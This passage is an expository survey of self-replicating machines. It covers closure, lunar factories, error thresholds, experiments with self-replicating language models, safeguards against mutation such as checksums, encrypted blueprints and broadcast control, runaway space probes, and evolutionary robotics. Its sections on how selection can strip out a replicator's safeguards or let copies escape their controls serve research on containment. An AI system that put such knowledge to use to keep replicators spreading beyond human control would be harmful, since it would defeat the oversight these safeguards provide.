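where O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil and E is the fraction that the factory manages to extract. Suppose an element makes up 1% of the factory but 0.02% of the soil, and the factory recovers half of it. Then R is 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.0002), or 100, so the factory has to dig up 100 kg of soil for every kilogram it grows. If it can extract every element from the same soil, the worst element determines the total. A factory that processed only 50 kg would get half of what it needed of that element, however much iron it had left over.

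Percentages of closure don't measure progress towards independence. A robot could make 99% of its own mass and still be unable to reproduce without a few grams of imported chips. Freitas and Zachary cite studies of manufacturing in space that found closure of 90 to 96% attainable, with the rest coming from Earth as "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Those studies looked at specific factories that did not replicate themselves, so the figures may be optimistic for a self-replicator.

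In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, the space engineer Alex Ellery argues for a much higher requirement, nearly 100% closure of matter, energy and information. The machine has to make all its own parts and every tool needed to make them. This is the right standard for a machine that has to reproduce without outside help, but one with a dependable supplier can manage with less.

Requiring the tools as well might seem to make the task endless, since each tool has parts that need further tools. Freitas and Zachary show when it ends. Suppose the manufacture of each kind of part requires, on average, *l* new kinds of part that the system did not already have. If the original design has P kinds, the full list is

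P + P*l* + P*l*² + … = P / (1 − *l*),

as long as *l* is less than 1. A design with 1,000 kinds of part would need 2,000 if *l* were 0.5 and 10,000 if it were 0.9. If *l* is 1 or more, the list never ends and closure is impossible.

This also explains why a whole industry is easier to close than one machine. An industry that already makes a million kinds of part needs few new kinds for a new product, so *l* is small. One chip plant can supply millions of robots, and no robot has to contain it. A single machine starts with a short list of parts, so almost every tool adds new ones to it. Even a workshop with about a dozen different machine tools can make nearly all of the tools' own parts if people run them and do the assembly.

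The world economy proves that closure is possible on a large enough scale, since its machines make all its other machines, but it includes billions of people. Freitas and Zachary noted that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy. Experiments since then have not settled the question, because the experimenters did not try to make the difficult parts.

### NASA's factory on the Moon

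The most detailed plan for a closed system came from NASA's 1980 summer study at Santa Clara University. The team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon. The seed would grow into a factory and could eventually build more seeds. The Moon was attractive because it has minerals and sunlight but is expensive and dangerous for human workers.

Robots would first melt lunar soil with concentrated sunlight to pave a platform, which would be 120 metres across for the first seed. Mining robots would dig soil from a ring around it, and a chemical plant would use acid to extract the elements. Casting machines and lasers would then turn these into parts for other robots to assemble. A roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts. The factory would grow outwards as a disc, with new machinery added around the edge.

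Freitas and Zachary assumed that the seed could make 100 tons of its own components a year. They chose a one-year replication time as a trial value rather than deriving it from tests, then checked that rough estimates for the subsystems were consistent with it. They called the design a proof of principle. The seed's weight was a compromise between what could be landed, roughly the payload of four Apollo missions, and the size that some equipment, such as the acid plant, needed to work efficiently.

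The factory's description would take about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. That was a formidable amount of memory in 1980, but it now fits on a cheap memory stick. Carrying out the plan without people is harder than storing it. The team considered letting workers on Earth operate the machines remotely, or even having people live in the factory. In either case, the factory could reproduce itself physically, while people supplied some of the information.

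Even a small gap in closure requires large imports as a system grows. Suppose that a 100-tonne system makes 96% of its own mass, the top of the range that Freitas and Zachary cite, and grows a thousandfold to 100,000 tonnes. Four per cent of the added 99,900 tonnes, or 3,996 tonnes, must be sent from Earth. That is about forty times the mass of the original seed, and landing it would have taken some 160 Apollo missions. With 90% closure, the imports would come to 9,990 tonnes. To keep the imports down to the mass of the seed, the system would have to make about 99.9% of its own mass.

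The factory also needs more imports as it grows. If it doubles every year, the last doubling alone requires 2,000 tonnes of them. If a supplier can send only a fixed amount each year, growth will soon become linear.

In 2012 Philip Metzger and three colleagues at NASA proposed a more gradual route in *Bootstrapping Space Industry*. The industry would begin with machines operated remotely from Earth that could not fully replicate themselves. Each generation would make more of its own equipment, until the industry reached full closure. Their simple model suggested that landing as little as 12 tonnes over about 20 years could be enough. By the end, the industry would weigh 156 tonnes and include 60 humanoid robots. Under a faster programme, it could reach as much as 40,000 tonnes, with 100,000 robots.

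In the smaller version, imports make up about 8% of the final mass, so its closure is close to what earlier studies thought attainable. The larger version requires the industry to make almost everything locally, including the difficult parts. Starting with incomplete closure is sensible because it postpones making these parts until there is an industry to do it, though they must still be made eventually.

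### Robots in robot factories

Robots have helped build robots for decades. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc announced a plant near Lake Yamanaka where industrial robots would make other industrial robots. According to Freitas and Zachary, the company expected to produce about $70 million worth of equipment in the first year with 100 supervisory staff. It hoped to produce $300 million worth within five years with 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual workforce.

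Robots have long done some of the machining and assembly in plants that make robots. Gershenson and Čejková wrote in 2021 that factories in which robots construct robots had never existed outside fiction, but this is true only of factories that need no people. The existing plants are further along than the self-copying robots of university laboratories in that they work with metal and make things that customers buy. Like the laboratory robots, they depend on outside suppliers for their chips and refined materials.

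Makers of humanoid robots have more recently announced similar plans, though not results. In 2025 the American company Figure said that its humanoids would help assemble more humanoids at its new factory. Another American company, Apptronik, said much the same about a production line it was planning with the manufacturer Jabil.

In October 2026, TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* reported that Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, was developing an AI system to let its humanoids improve without input from human engineers. This is the company's own account of unfinished work. If it succeeds, the robots will get better at controlling their bodies, not at building new robots. According to the headline, production of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, was also ramping up to 20,000 a week, or about a million a year. That output would make motors and joints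 for humanoids much cheaper, but it would not show how much of the work robots had done.

A useful demonstration would include data on what share of the assembly steps robots completed without help, how often people had to step in, and which parts came from outside. Until a company publishes such data, a humanoid robot working on a line that builds humanoids is evidence of automation but only weak evidence of self-replication.

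### How fast could robot industry grow?

How quickly such an industry could double depends mostly on how much equipment it produces each year relative to how much it already has. If every tonne of machinery, buildings and power plant produces *k* tonnes of the same mixture each year, and all of it goes back into growth, the doubling time is about 0.69 / *k* years. An industry that takes ten years to produce its own weight in equipment therefore doubles about every seven years. Wear lengthens the doubling time because some of the output has to replace old machines.

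Freitas and Zachary's lunar seed has a *k* of 1. They considered two ways it could grow. If each seed worked alone on its own copy, the number would double every year. Allowing a year for setting up, there would be 512 seeds after ten years, able to produce 51,200 tons a year. In the faster version, all the machines work together, so the Nth seed takes only 1/N of a year to build. The time needed to reach N seeds is

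T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N years,

which means that the number soon doubles about every eight months. Output would reach roughly a million tons a year after ten years and more than four billion after eighteen, about as much as all human industry produced at the time. With yearly doubling, the figure after eighteen years would be only 13 million tons. An assumption about how well machines share work thus makes a difference of about three hundredfold.

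Closure matters even more, because at 96% closure a factory adding four billion tons a year would need to import 160 million tons a year. Space could also limit growth. Freitas and Zachary mention an argument that units packed side by side on a plane soon enclose one another, after which the total can grow only with the square of time. They reply that a well-designed factory could move materials and equipment through its interior, which would postpone the problem until the factory ran out of suitable ground.

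Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought made a more recent estimate for industry on Earth in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They argued that once AI had taken over the mental work, fully automated robot factories using existing physical technology could replicate themselves about once a year. That is much faster than any national economy has grown, and the forecast is for an industry that does not exist yet. Mines, power stations and chip plants would have to keep up, and these often take several years to build today. Robots working around the clock might shorten that considerably, but if chip production still took longer to double than the number of factories, the factories would eventually have to wait for chips.

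We can learn little about any of this from the fast copying in laboratories. To keep the Cornell robots doubling every two and a half minutes for fifty minutes, someone would first have had to manufacture four million cubes.

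## Copying errors and what can be inherited

A robot that welds a joint badly while building its offspring has made a copying error, but the defect usually ends with that offspring because the description is still correct. If the parent instead miscopies a line of the description, the offspring may be normal, because the parent built it from the original, but later generations will inherit the change. The second premise of the argument depends on inherited errors like this.

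Some building errors can also be passed on. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, who pointed out that a robot arm with a fault might tend to build arms with the same fault, even if the blueprint doesn't change. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compared such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. Probably few faults both reproduce themselves and leave the machine working. McMullin and colleagues distinguish limited heredity, in which only a small number of variants can be passed on, from unlimited heredity, in which indefinitely many can. Self-copying faults probably provide only limited heredity, whereas a long blueprint can provide unlimited heredity.

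A machine that copies its parent by inspection can also pass on damage, but only damage that the inspection detects. Suthakorn and Chirikjian (2006), in *Toward Self-Replication of Robot Control Circuitry by Self-Inspection*, describe two such devices that their students built. In one, a reading head moves along a control circuit whose components each carry a black-and-white code. The head's signal passes through the circuit and makes a feeder release the matching component, and the components slide down a ramp to form a copy. The device has no stored list of parts, so if someone swapped one component for another kind and the circuit still worked, the copy would have the swap too. But the head reads only the codes, so if a transistor had burnt out and its code was intact, the copy would get a working transistor.

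Freitas and Merkle also report Peter Silcox's warning that, with self-inspection, a random fault could disable a part meant to prevent evolution, and all later copies would then lack it. Freitas and Merkle suggest spreading such controls through the whole machine, so that a copy without them does not work at all.

### Why most changes are fatal

A random change to a program usually breaks it. In most programming languages, working programs are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, a problem that *Learning and Complexity in Genetic Auto-Adaptive Systems* calls brittleness. The parts of a program depend on each other's exact details. If one line saves a file and another opens it by name, changing a letter of the name in either line prevents the program from finding the file. Blueprints are brittle for the same reason, because a random change to the diameter of a shaft does not also change the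 bearing it has to fit.

Tom Ray, who designed Tierra, reduced the problem by giving its programs a set of only 32 instructions, each coded in five bits. Five bits have exactly 32 combinations, so flipping any bit produces another valid instruction, though the altered program may still fail.

Even ordinary software tolerates some kinds of change. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly deleted, copied or swapped whole statements or machine instructions in 22 programs. On average, 36.8% of these changes left a program that still passed all its tests, compared with 21.2% for the most fragile program. For example, a program that sorts the left half of a list and then the right half gives the same result if the order is reversed. A program that passes its tests may still be damaged, although the results depended only slightly on how much of the code the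 tests covered. These edits rearranged code that already worked, which is less disruptive than changing single characters.

A program that can copy itself may still be unable to evolve. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, generated three billion random programs in Avida, another simulated world of self-copying programs, and found 170 that could reproduce. After 1,000 generations, most had at least doubled their fitness, but about 3% had not. In principle, every possible mutation could be lethal to a particular self-replicator.

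Avida's usual ancestor, a program written by people, did worse than random self-replicators at evolving new abilities. Only one of ten populations descended from it evolved any, whereas all 58 random self-replicators of the same length did so in at least one of ten attempts. This is weak evidence that human designs leave less room for useful variation, because it comes from a single program.

### The error threshold

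Even when selection can remove copying errors, it can't keep up if they occur too often. The chemist Manfred Eigen introduced this idea, called the error threshold, in 1971, according to *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011).

Suppose the best variant in a population leaves σ times as many offspring as the others do on average. Its description has L symbols, and copying gets each symbol wrong with probability u.

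- The chance of copying one symbol correctly is 1 − u.
- The chance of copying all L correctly is (1 − u)^L, which is the copying fidelity.
- Relative to the rest of the population, the number of exact copies changes by a factor of σ(1 − u)^L each generation.

The best variant therefore persists only if

σ(1 − u)^L > 1.

Taking logarithms gives L < ln σ / −ln(1 − u). When u is small, −ln(1 − u) is almost equal to u, so the limit is about

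L < ln σ / u.

*Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics* (2024) gives an example with σ = 2 and u = 0.01, where the limit on the description's length is 69 symbols. If u is 10⁻⁴, the limit is about 6,900. Beyond the limit, errors build up faster than selection removes them, and the population loses its best design even though no better one has appeared.

Copying accuracy affects the maximum length of the description much more than the best variant's advantage does. Making the error rate u ten times smaller allows a description ten times as long. Raising σ to get the same effect would mean increasing the best variant's advantage from twofold to about a thousandfold.

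*Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) gives error rates between one in 100 and one in 1,000 for molecules that copy themselves without proofreading, which limits their length to roughly 100 to 1,000 symbols. Bacteria make about one error per billion symbols copied, according to the National Academies' *Build a Synthetic Self-Replicator*. At that rate, a sequence with a twofold reproductive advantage over its miscopied versions could be nearly 700 million symbols long, and a typical bacterium needs only a few million.

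Digital copying can be more accurate still. Suppose a robot's blueprint has a billion bits and u is 10⁻¹². About one copy in a thousand would then contain an error. The blueprint is almost 700 times shorter than the limit for σ = 2, so selection could easily preserve it. Evolution would still be possible, because if a million such robots each made one copy, about a thousand of the copies would have altered blueprints.

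The formula treats every error as harmful. If 30% of errors did no harm, the longest working design that could persist in the earlier example would be about 9,900 symbols instead of 6,900. If instead nearly every error is fatal, there are no inferior relatives to outcompete, and each machine only has to leave more than one exact copy on average to keep its line from dying out.

### Self-replicating language models

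In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) got small language models (programs trained to predict text) to reproduce with errors and evolve. Each model's genome is a piece of Python code. A surrounding program, which Hintze calls the box, runs this code to build a new model and train it on the genome's text until the model has nearly memorised it. The box then prompts the new model with "Let there be life!", and the model writes out the genome one byte at a time. The box picks each byte at random according to the model's probabilities, so a model that has memorised the genome less well makes more copying errors, which are the mutations.

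The box runs the genome as a program and also uses it as the text to copy, as in von Neumann's design. It applies the same rules to every model and never edits a genome. But it supplies the computer and Python, so the models have low closure.

The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, which was 1,791 bytes long. Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations and took 20 offspring from each generation. The numbers of exact copies were 14, 15 and 14, which implies an error rate of about two per 10,000 bytes. The other 17 offspring could not reproduce. In one, the box could not find the trained model because a file name was misspelt.

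Hintze then added about a thousand bytes of comments, which Python ignores. In one offspring, the word "ever" in a comment had become "evs." All 20 of its children inherited the change, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those children. This was heritable variation, but it had no effect on the models.

For selection to improve the models, errors had to change them in small steps. Hintze wrote 48 "genes" as comment lines, each a simple arithmetic step such as "subtract 10 from r". A decoder in the genome added them up to set the model's size, learning rate and other training settings. The description tolerated change because a damaged gene shifted one of these settings a little instead of crashing the program.

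The starting model had a deliberately low copying fidelity of about 5.5%. Its computing budget allowed 24 offspring, so it produced an average of about 1.3 exact copies, barely enough to replace itself. In a population of 100, only 7 to 12 models were viable in each of the first three generations after the start. By generation 16, two mutations had raised average fidelity to 92%. Each deleted a line break, which fused two genes and disabled both. One mutation made the model slightly larger, and the other raised its learning rate. All 88 viable models in the last generation carried both mutations.

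An earlier run failed because Hintze chose parents by how little training they used. In generation 17, a mutant that hardly trained filled 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

Anything that selection did not act on tended to decay. Two lineages of models lost information from their genomes without copying becoming harder. One carried a short story and lost words from it. The other carried 100 facts, and after 300 steps, 26 of the lines containing them had changed and the model could answer only 84 of the 100 questions.

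### Models that copied their own weights

A language model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine its output. Copying weights takes much less computation than training a new model, but exact copying produces no variation. Hintze therefore tried a design in which each model wrote a program that copied its weights and randomly altered a few of them.

The program also contained a table for controlling a simulated agent, which had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. With the first table, the agent got 40 of 80 trials right, and models with better tables were more likely to become parents. At each of four mutation rates, Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models for up to 5,000 generations. Average scores among viable models rose from 50% to only 57–60% and then stopped improving.

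At the highest mutation rate, one change per 10,000 weights, a copy of the 10,761 weights contained about one altered weight. Most of these populations died out. Twelve survived because, independently in each, a mutation had placed a comment sign in the line of code that altered the weights. Python ignored the rest of the line, so the models made exact copies. When Hintze gave exact copies a fitness of zero in 80 further populations, all 80 died out.

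Most of the problems came from mutating the code and the table together. Code made up 1,430 of the 2,030 bytes each model wrote, so most mutations that changed the program damaged its ability to copy rather than its table.

A different design avoided this by varying only the part under selection. Each model again had a text genome, and it trained its offspring on copies of this genome in which some of the 64 letters that controlled the agent had been replaced at random. The offspring differed from their parent in about four of those letters, while the rest of the genome stayed mostly intact. An outside program bred the line by keeping the best performers. The line reached a perfect score after 107 steps, but a mutation at step 97 had damaged the mechanism that produced the variation, leaving it unable to write three of its twelve letters.

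### What a model loses by teaching its offspring

These models had at most about a million weights and did little besides reproduce. Hintze also tested Qwen3-0.6B, a real but small model with 600 million weights. Its genome could not contain everything it had learned from about 36 trillion tokens (pieces of text), so the parent wrote many samples, and a new model with random weights learned to match the parent's predictions on them.

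The genome was much easier to pass on than knowledge. After about a billion tokens of teaching, most of the genomes that the child wrote were viable. After two billion, the child had only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on seven standard tests. The teaching took about two days on a specialised H200 processor or three on a high-end consumer graphics card. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at 41% of the parent's advantage, but a straight line fits the scores about as well, so it is unclear how much further teaching would help.

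Teaching 100 children with ten billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. A large developer could do it much faster. The bigger problem is that each generation would probably lose more knowledge, especially knowledge that the parent seldom produces in its samples.

Qwen3-0.6B was also too small to write a working genome, so Hintze had to train it to do so. Five leading commercial models and two open models of about 30 billion weights wrote one from a description of the box. The models that can write a self-replicator are therefore much larger than Qwen3-0.6B, which already took a lot of resources to copy by teaching.

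### Why selection can bring evolution to a halt

Selection tends to favour accurate copying, even though a population that copies perfectly can no longer adapt. Hintze's frozen populations are an extreme case of this. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a variant that makes fewer copying errors immediately leaves more viable offspring. A higher mutation rate helps only when a rare useful mutation appears, which may be many generations later.

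Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, studied how mutation rates evolve in digital organisms. Adaptation was fastest at a mutation rate above zero but not very high. Selection failed to settle on that rate when the organisms had to pass through worse designs to reach better ones.

Organisms never eliminate copying errors. Better proofreading takes energy and time, and once errors are rare, the advantage of making them rarer is too small for selection to act on reliably. Computers have no comparable limit, because they routinely copy files exactly, with little energy or time. Robots with digital descriptions could therefore stop evolving much more easily than bacteria could.

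*Error Thresholds on Dynamic Fitness-Landscapes* shows that in a changing environment, useful copying fidelity has an upper limit as well as a lower one, because a population that copies too accurately cannot adapt fast enough. But if a population has already lost all its variation, selection has nothing to act on. Something outside the population, such as damage or a programmer, would have to introduce new variation before it could evolve again.

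In these experiments, the most promising way to make machines evolve is to protect the copying machinery and allow variation elsewhere. This is hard because the mechanism that produces the variation can also mutate.

### Designing machines that cannot evolve

Engineers who want self-replicating machines for manufacturing aim to prevent evolution. Freitas and Merkle make it a design rule that such a system should be unable to evolve new structures or abilities. They recommend exact copying and no exchange of instructions between machines, because exchanges would create new combinations. They also recommend brittle designs, so that small changes reliably produce machines that don't work.

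A machine can check a copied blueprint with a checksum, a short number computed from the whole text, and stop building if the number is wrong. A 32-bit checksum misses about one random alteration in four billion. In the earlier example, with one altered copy in a thousand, an undetected random change would occur about once in four trillion copies. Engineers can lower this rate about as far as they like by using a longer checksum.

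The weak point is the machinery that does the checking. A badly built checker might accept anything, although the offspring would normally get a sound one from the unchanged blueprint. The failure would become permanent only if the broken checker let through an alteration that removed the checker from the blueprint. This should be very unlikely in any one machine, but a large population would have many chances for it to happen. Selection also will not maintain a safeguard that isn't needed for reproduction, as Hintze's decaying facts suggest, and it will favour machines that have lost the safeguard if it slows reproduction.

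The Foresight Guidelines, safety rules that nanotechnology researchers drew up in 1999 and 2000, include a way to make reproduction depend on the safeguard. Freitas and Merkle report that the guidelines call for encrypting the blueprint so that any copying error turns it into nonsense. A machine then can't build anything from an altered blueprint. The encryption must spread each error through the whole text, since with many common forms of encryption a wrong bit garbles only a small part.

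A more drastic option, which Freitas and Merkle call the broadcast architecture, is to leave the blueprint out of the machines and send them building instructions from an outside transmitter. The machines then have no description of themselves to pass on, so most of the second premise fails. The operator can also stop reproduction by turning off the transmitter, though a mistake in the broadcast would reach every machine at once.

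Brittleness seems less dependable, because the results of Schulte and colleagues suggest that human designs can be quite tolerant of small changes. Yudkowsky argued, plausibly, that organisms tolerate such changes because they evolved through them, though human designers make large jumps and produce precise patterns that break easily. Designers would have to test how many likely changes leave the machine working, as Yudkowsky himself proposed.

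### Mutation in space probes

The longest argument about whether such safeguards would work concerns self-replicating probes, which nobody has built. Such a probe could fly to another star, build copies of itself from local material and send them onwards. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, cites estimates that these probes could fill the galaxy in 4 million to 300 million years, a small fraction of its age. If other civilisations exist, why have we not found any of their probes? This is a version of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why there is no sign of extraterrestrial intelligence.

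In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman argued, in reply to Frank Tipler, that a cautious civilisation would never build self-replicating probes, because a mutant might multiply without limit and consume the galaxy. Tipler had already proposed that engineers could prevent any mutated probe from functioning. Wiley defends Tipler by pointing to the reliability of computer memory and by comparing runaway probes to cancer. Filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, while a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, often without developing a malignant tumour.

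The comparison is helpful but not decisive, because it assumes that a probe would copy itself at least as reliably as a human cell. A cancer also normally dies with its patient, whereas a runaway line of probes could continue to spread and evolve. Wiley's stronger argument is that designers can plan for errors in advance, which evolution cannot do. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) likewise argues that probes would probably be at least as well protected as organisms.

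Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that mutant probes might prey on other probes and slow their spread. Wiley replied that the predators would struggle to catch probes already moving outwards at full speed, because the predators would also have to stop to reproduce. In the simulations reported in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019), predators reduced the number of ordinary probes, but large numbers survived across the galaxy. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) also concludes that mutant probes do not resolve the Fermi paradox.

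The 2022 paper considers probes that recognise their own kind and accept small mutations. If each probe compared its offspring with a fixed original, no descendant could stray far from it, but if each compared them only with itself, a series of acceptable changes could add up to a completely different machine.

*Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) describes how self-replicating probes could deteriorate even if their software is copied perfectly. Slightly inaccurate machines build less accurate ones, and the inaccuracy grows with each generation. A checksum on the software cannot prevent this. In Kowald's illustrative model, each generation keeps 95% of its parent's quality, and reproduction stops when quality falls below 10% of the original, which happens after 45 generations. If the stars are five light years apart, the probes never get more than 225 light years from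 home.

Kowald accepts that engineers could avoid this, since living cells do. Above a critical level of accuracy, errors in a cell's protein-making machinery settle at a stable rate instead of growing. He argues that no civilisation would bother to reach that level, because accurate probes take longer to build and their makers would not live to see distant results. This is a strong assumption to make about every civilisation, and one exception could be enough to fill the galaxy with probes.

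*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) replies that error-correcting codes would prevent mutation and Kowald's catastrophe. It also proposes a limit on the number of generations, like the limit on how often many human cells can divide. The codes would protect the blueprint but would not stop a worn tool from making a worse tool. A generation limit would stop long-term evolution if it held, but it would have to allow about 20,000 generations for a line of probes to cross the galaxy in steps of five light years.

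A better answer to Kowald is that inaccurate tools do not have to produce even less accurate ones. Toolmakers have long made very flat metal plates from rougher ones by working three plates against each other in turn. A probe could also measure its parts against something that does not wear out, such as the wavelength of a particular kind of light. Each generation could then correct the building errors of the last, while the checksum protected the blueprint.

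## Selection among robots, and who does the selecting

The third premise of the argument is that some inherited changes will affect how many copies a machine leaves, since only those changes matter to evolution. Roboticists have applied selection to robots since the early 1990s, and later generations usually perform better than earlier ones. But in almost all of these experiments, a program copied the designs and chose among them, and the robots did not build their successors.

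To help tell one kind of selection from another, we can ask who makes the copies, who introduces the variation, and who decides which variants reproduce.

In natural selection, organisms copy themselves, variation comes from copying errors and from the mixing of parents' genes, and nobody decides which organisms reproduce. Slow hares leave fewer young because foxes catch more of them. Breeding works the same way, except that a farmer decides which animals mate.

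An evolutionary algorithm, the usual method in evolutionary robotics, scores, copies and alters genomes in software. It scores each one with a fitness function, a rule written by the programmer, then makes altered copies of those with high scores. Roboticists call the score "fitness", but in biology fitness is the expected number of offspring, whereas the algorithm's score determines that number. An evolutionary algorithm is therefore a kind of breeding, except that the algorithm also does the reproducing, which a breeder leaves to the animals.

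Selection becomes breeding when a person or program ranks individuals and uses the ranking to decide which ones reproduce. People can design an environment without doing this. A microbiologist who adds a drug to a flask, for example, determines what the bacteria have to survive but does not choose which ones reproduce.

### What selection does to an average

In 1970 George Price, an American who had taught himself population genetics, published an equation that divides any change in a population's average into two parts. The first is the effect of some individuals leaving more copies than others. The second is the average difference between copies and their parents. In symbols,

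Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄.

Here z is a trait, such as a robot's speed, and w is the number of copies the robot leaves. Δz is the average speed of its copies minus its own speed. A bar means an average over the population. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if faster robots tend to leave more copies. E is an average over the parents, and the w inside it gives more weight to parents with more copies.

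Suppose half the robots have a speed of 10 and make 3 copies each, while the other half have a speed of 8 and make 2. The average speed is 9 and the average number of copies is 2.5. The fast robots are 1 above the average speed and 0.5 above the average number of copies, and the slow ones are below by the same amounts. Multiplying the two differences gives 0.5 for both types, so the covariance is 0.5. Dividing that by the average number of copies gives 0.2. If the copies are exactly like their parents, the second term is zero and the average speed rises from 9 to 9.2. Counting the offspring gives the same answer, because three out of every five have a speed of 10 and two have a speed of 8.

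Now suppose the copies are on average 0.3 slower than their parents. The second term becomes −0.3, and the average falls by 0.1, to 8.9. The population gets slower even though the fast robots leave 1.5 times as many copies as the slow ones. The error threshold also describes how bad copying can counteract selection, but Price's equation applies to any measurable trait and includes the effects of worn tools as well as altered blueprints.

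Even with perfect copying, the gains shrink. The second round of selection adds about 0.185 and the third adds less. After ten rounds the average is 9.97, and it can never pass 10 without new variants, because no robot in the population is faster than that.

The equation does not explain why speed and copying are correlated. If light robots are both faster and cheaper to build, the average speed will rise even if speed is useless. The equation also gives the same result whether foxes, a farmer or a program determined the number of copies, so measuring selection in a population of robots does not show that it is natural selection.

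### Breeding drivers, hunters and helpers

The wheeled robots that Floreano and Keller describe show how much breeding can achieve. In one experiment, three populations of 80 individuals evolved in a looping maze, with a score that rewarded efficient movement. Within 100 generations, most robots could avoid collisions. The robots were round and could drive in either direction, but they had six distance sensors on one side and two on the other. In all three populations, the best robots developed two habits that the programmers had not written into the score. They drove with the six sensors in front, and they kept to about half their top speed. The sensors updated only every 300 milliseconds, too slowly to detect walls in time at full speed.

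In another experiment, a population of 100 evolved for 200 generations on real robots. A simulated battery ran down after a third of each trial, and a black patch on the floor recharged it. The score rewarded speed and distance from the walls, but not visits to the patch. The best robots explored widely and returned to the patch with about 10% of their charge left, because a robot with a flat battery could not score. The environment did some of the selecting, but a program still ranked the robots.

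Opponents can also be part of the environment. Eighty predators with cameras evolved against 80 prey that could move twice as fast, in ten simulated runs of 100 generations and three runs of 25 generations with real robots. In one simulated run, the predators first learned to intercept the prey, and the prey then learned to wait and back away. Later the predators backed against a wall and waited for prey to pass, because the prey's sensors detected white walls better than predators, but this strategy did not last either.

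Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, also discusses an experiment on altruism, with a population of 1,000 in teams of ten over 300 generations. Any robot could push a small token to the goal and earn a point for itself. A large token took at least two robots but earned a point for everyone in the team. When both kinds of token were available, teams of unrelated robots evolved to push small tokens, while teams of relatives evolved to push large ones at some cost to the individuals who did so. This agrees with Hamilton's rule, by which helping spreads if

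r × b > c,

where r is the relatedness of helper and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. At a relatedness of 0.25, the benefit has to be more than four times the cost. Between exact copies, r is 1, so any help that does more good than it costs can spread. Self-replicators with accurate copying would often have near-identical neighbours, and selection might then favour cooperation among them. In the experiment, though, the researchers determined who was related to whom.

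Floreano and Keller present such results as evidence for the power of natural selection. Winfield argues that evolutionary robotics, which he calls "robot husbandry", models artificial selection instead. He is right, but the experiments are still good evidence that selection can produce useful behaviour that nobody specified.

Winfield's other reservation is that these populations do not evolve very far. People have to design the first generation, and the number of robots and generations is usually small. His example is Tadros, swimming robots that biologists used to study the backbones of early fish. The robots competed three at a time to reach and circle a light over ten generations, and only the stiffness and length of their tails evolved. He says an experiment like this can model how an existing backbone improves, but not how backbones first evolved.

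### From simulation to the ground

In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved whole robot bodies along with the networks that controlled them. The simulated robots consisted of bars, joints and actuators that changed length, and were scored on how far they moved across a flat surface. According to Floreano and Keller, Lipson and Pollack ran 300 generations of selection in simulation and then made the best designs with a 3D printer. *Toward Growing Robots* notes that people still had to assemble the parts and add the motors. A program copied, mutated and selected the designs, and the physical robots, which were built only at the end, had no offspring.

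*Robot Evolution* (2021) reports that most work in the field has followed this pattern or stopped before printing. Simulation is attractive because a computer can test thousands of designs without building any. The drawback is that a design may perform differently in the world than in simulation, a difference roboticists call the reality gap.

If a mistake in the simulator lets some design score highly, selection will tend to find that design and spread it, whereas an engineer designing a robot by hand might never run into the mistake. *Embodied Evolution* (Watson, Ficici and Pollack, 2002) discusses controllers that fail on real robots because they exploit features found only in the simulator. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) mentions a similar problem with bodies. Earlier robots had evolved to crawl or slide across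 a simulated floor, and they worked in reality only on carefully prepared surfaces.

As a remedy, Nick Jakobi proposed randomising everything the simulator cannot model accurately, so that no successful behaviour can depend on it. Watson and colleagues object that someone has to know in advance which features of the environment matter, and this gets harder as robots and their surroundings become more complicated.

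Yu and colleagues at Northwestern University used this kind of randomisation in a search for modular robot designs. Each module is a pair of sticks joined by a sphere that contains a motor, a battery and a computer. Two modules can join in 435 ways, and five in roughly a hundred billion. The researchers trained a neural network to compress these configurations into a "genome" of eight numbers. For every design they tried, they trained a controller in simulation while varying the mass, friction and dimensions of the modules. They then built three of the designs that the search had found, with three, four and five modules.

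All three had trained only on a flat simulated surface, but they walked across grass, gravel, sand, mud and tree roots without further training. Their order of speed on a flat surface also matched the simulation, but this is weak evidence by itself because three robots would finish in the predicted order by luck one time in six. The outdoor tests are much better evidence that the reality gap has become manageable for walking. Other kinds of movement may be harder. Winfield notes that the forces between a swimming robot's tail and the water are difficult to simulate.

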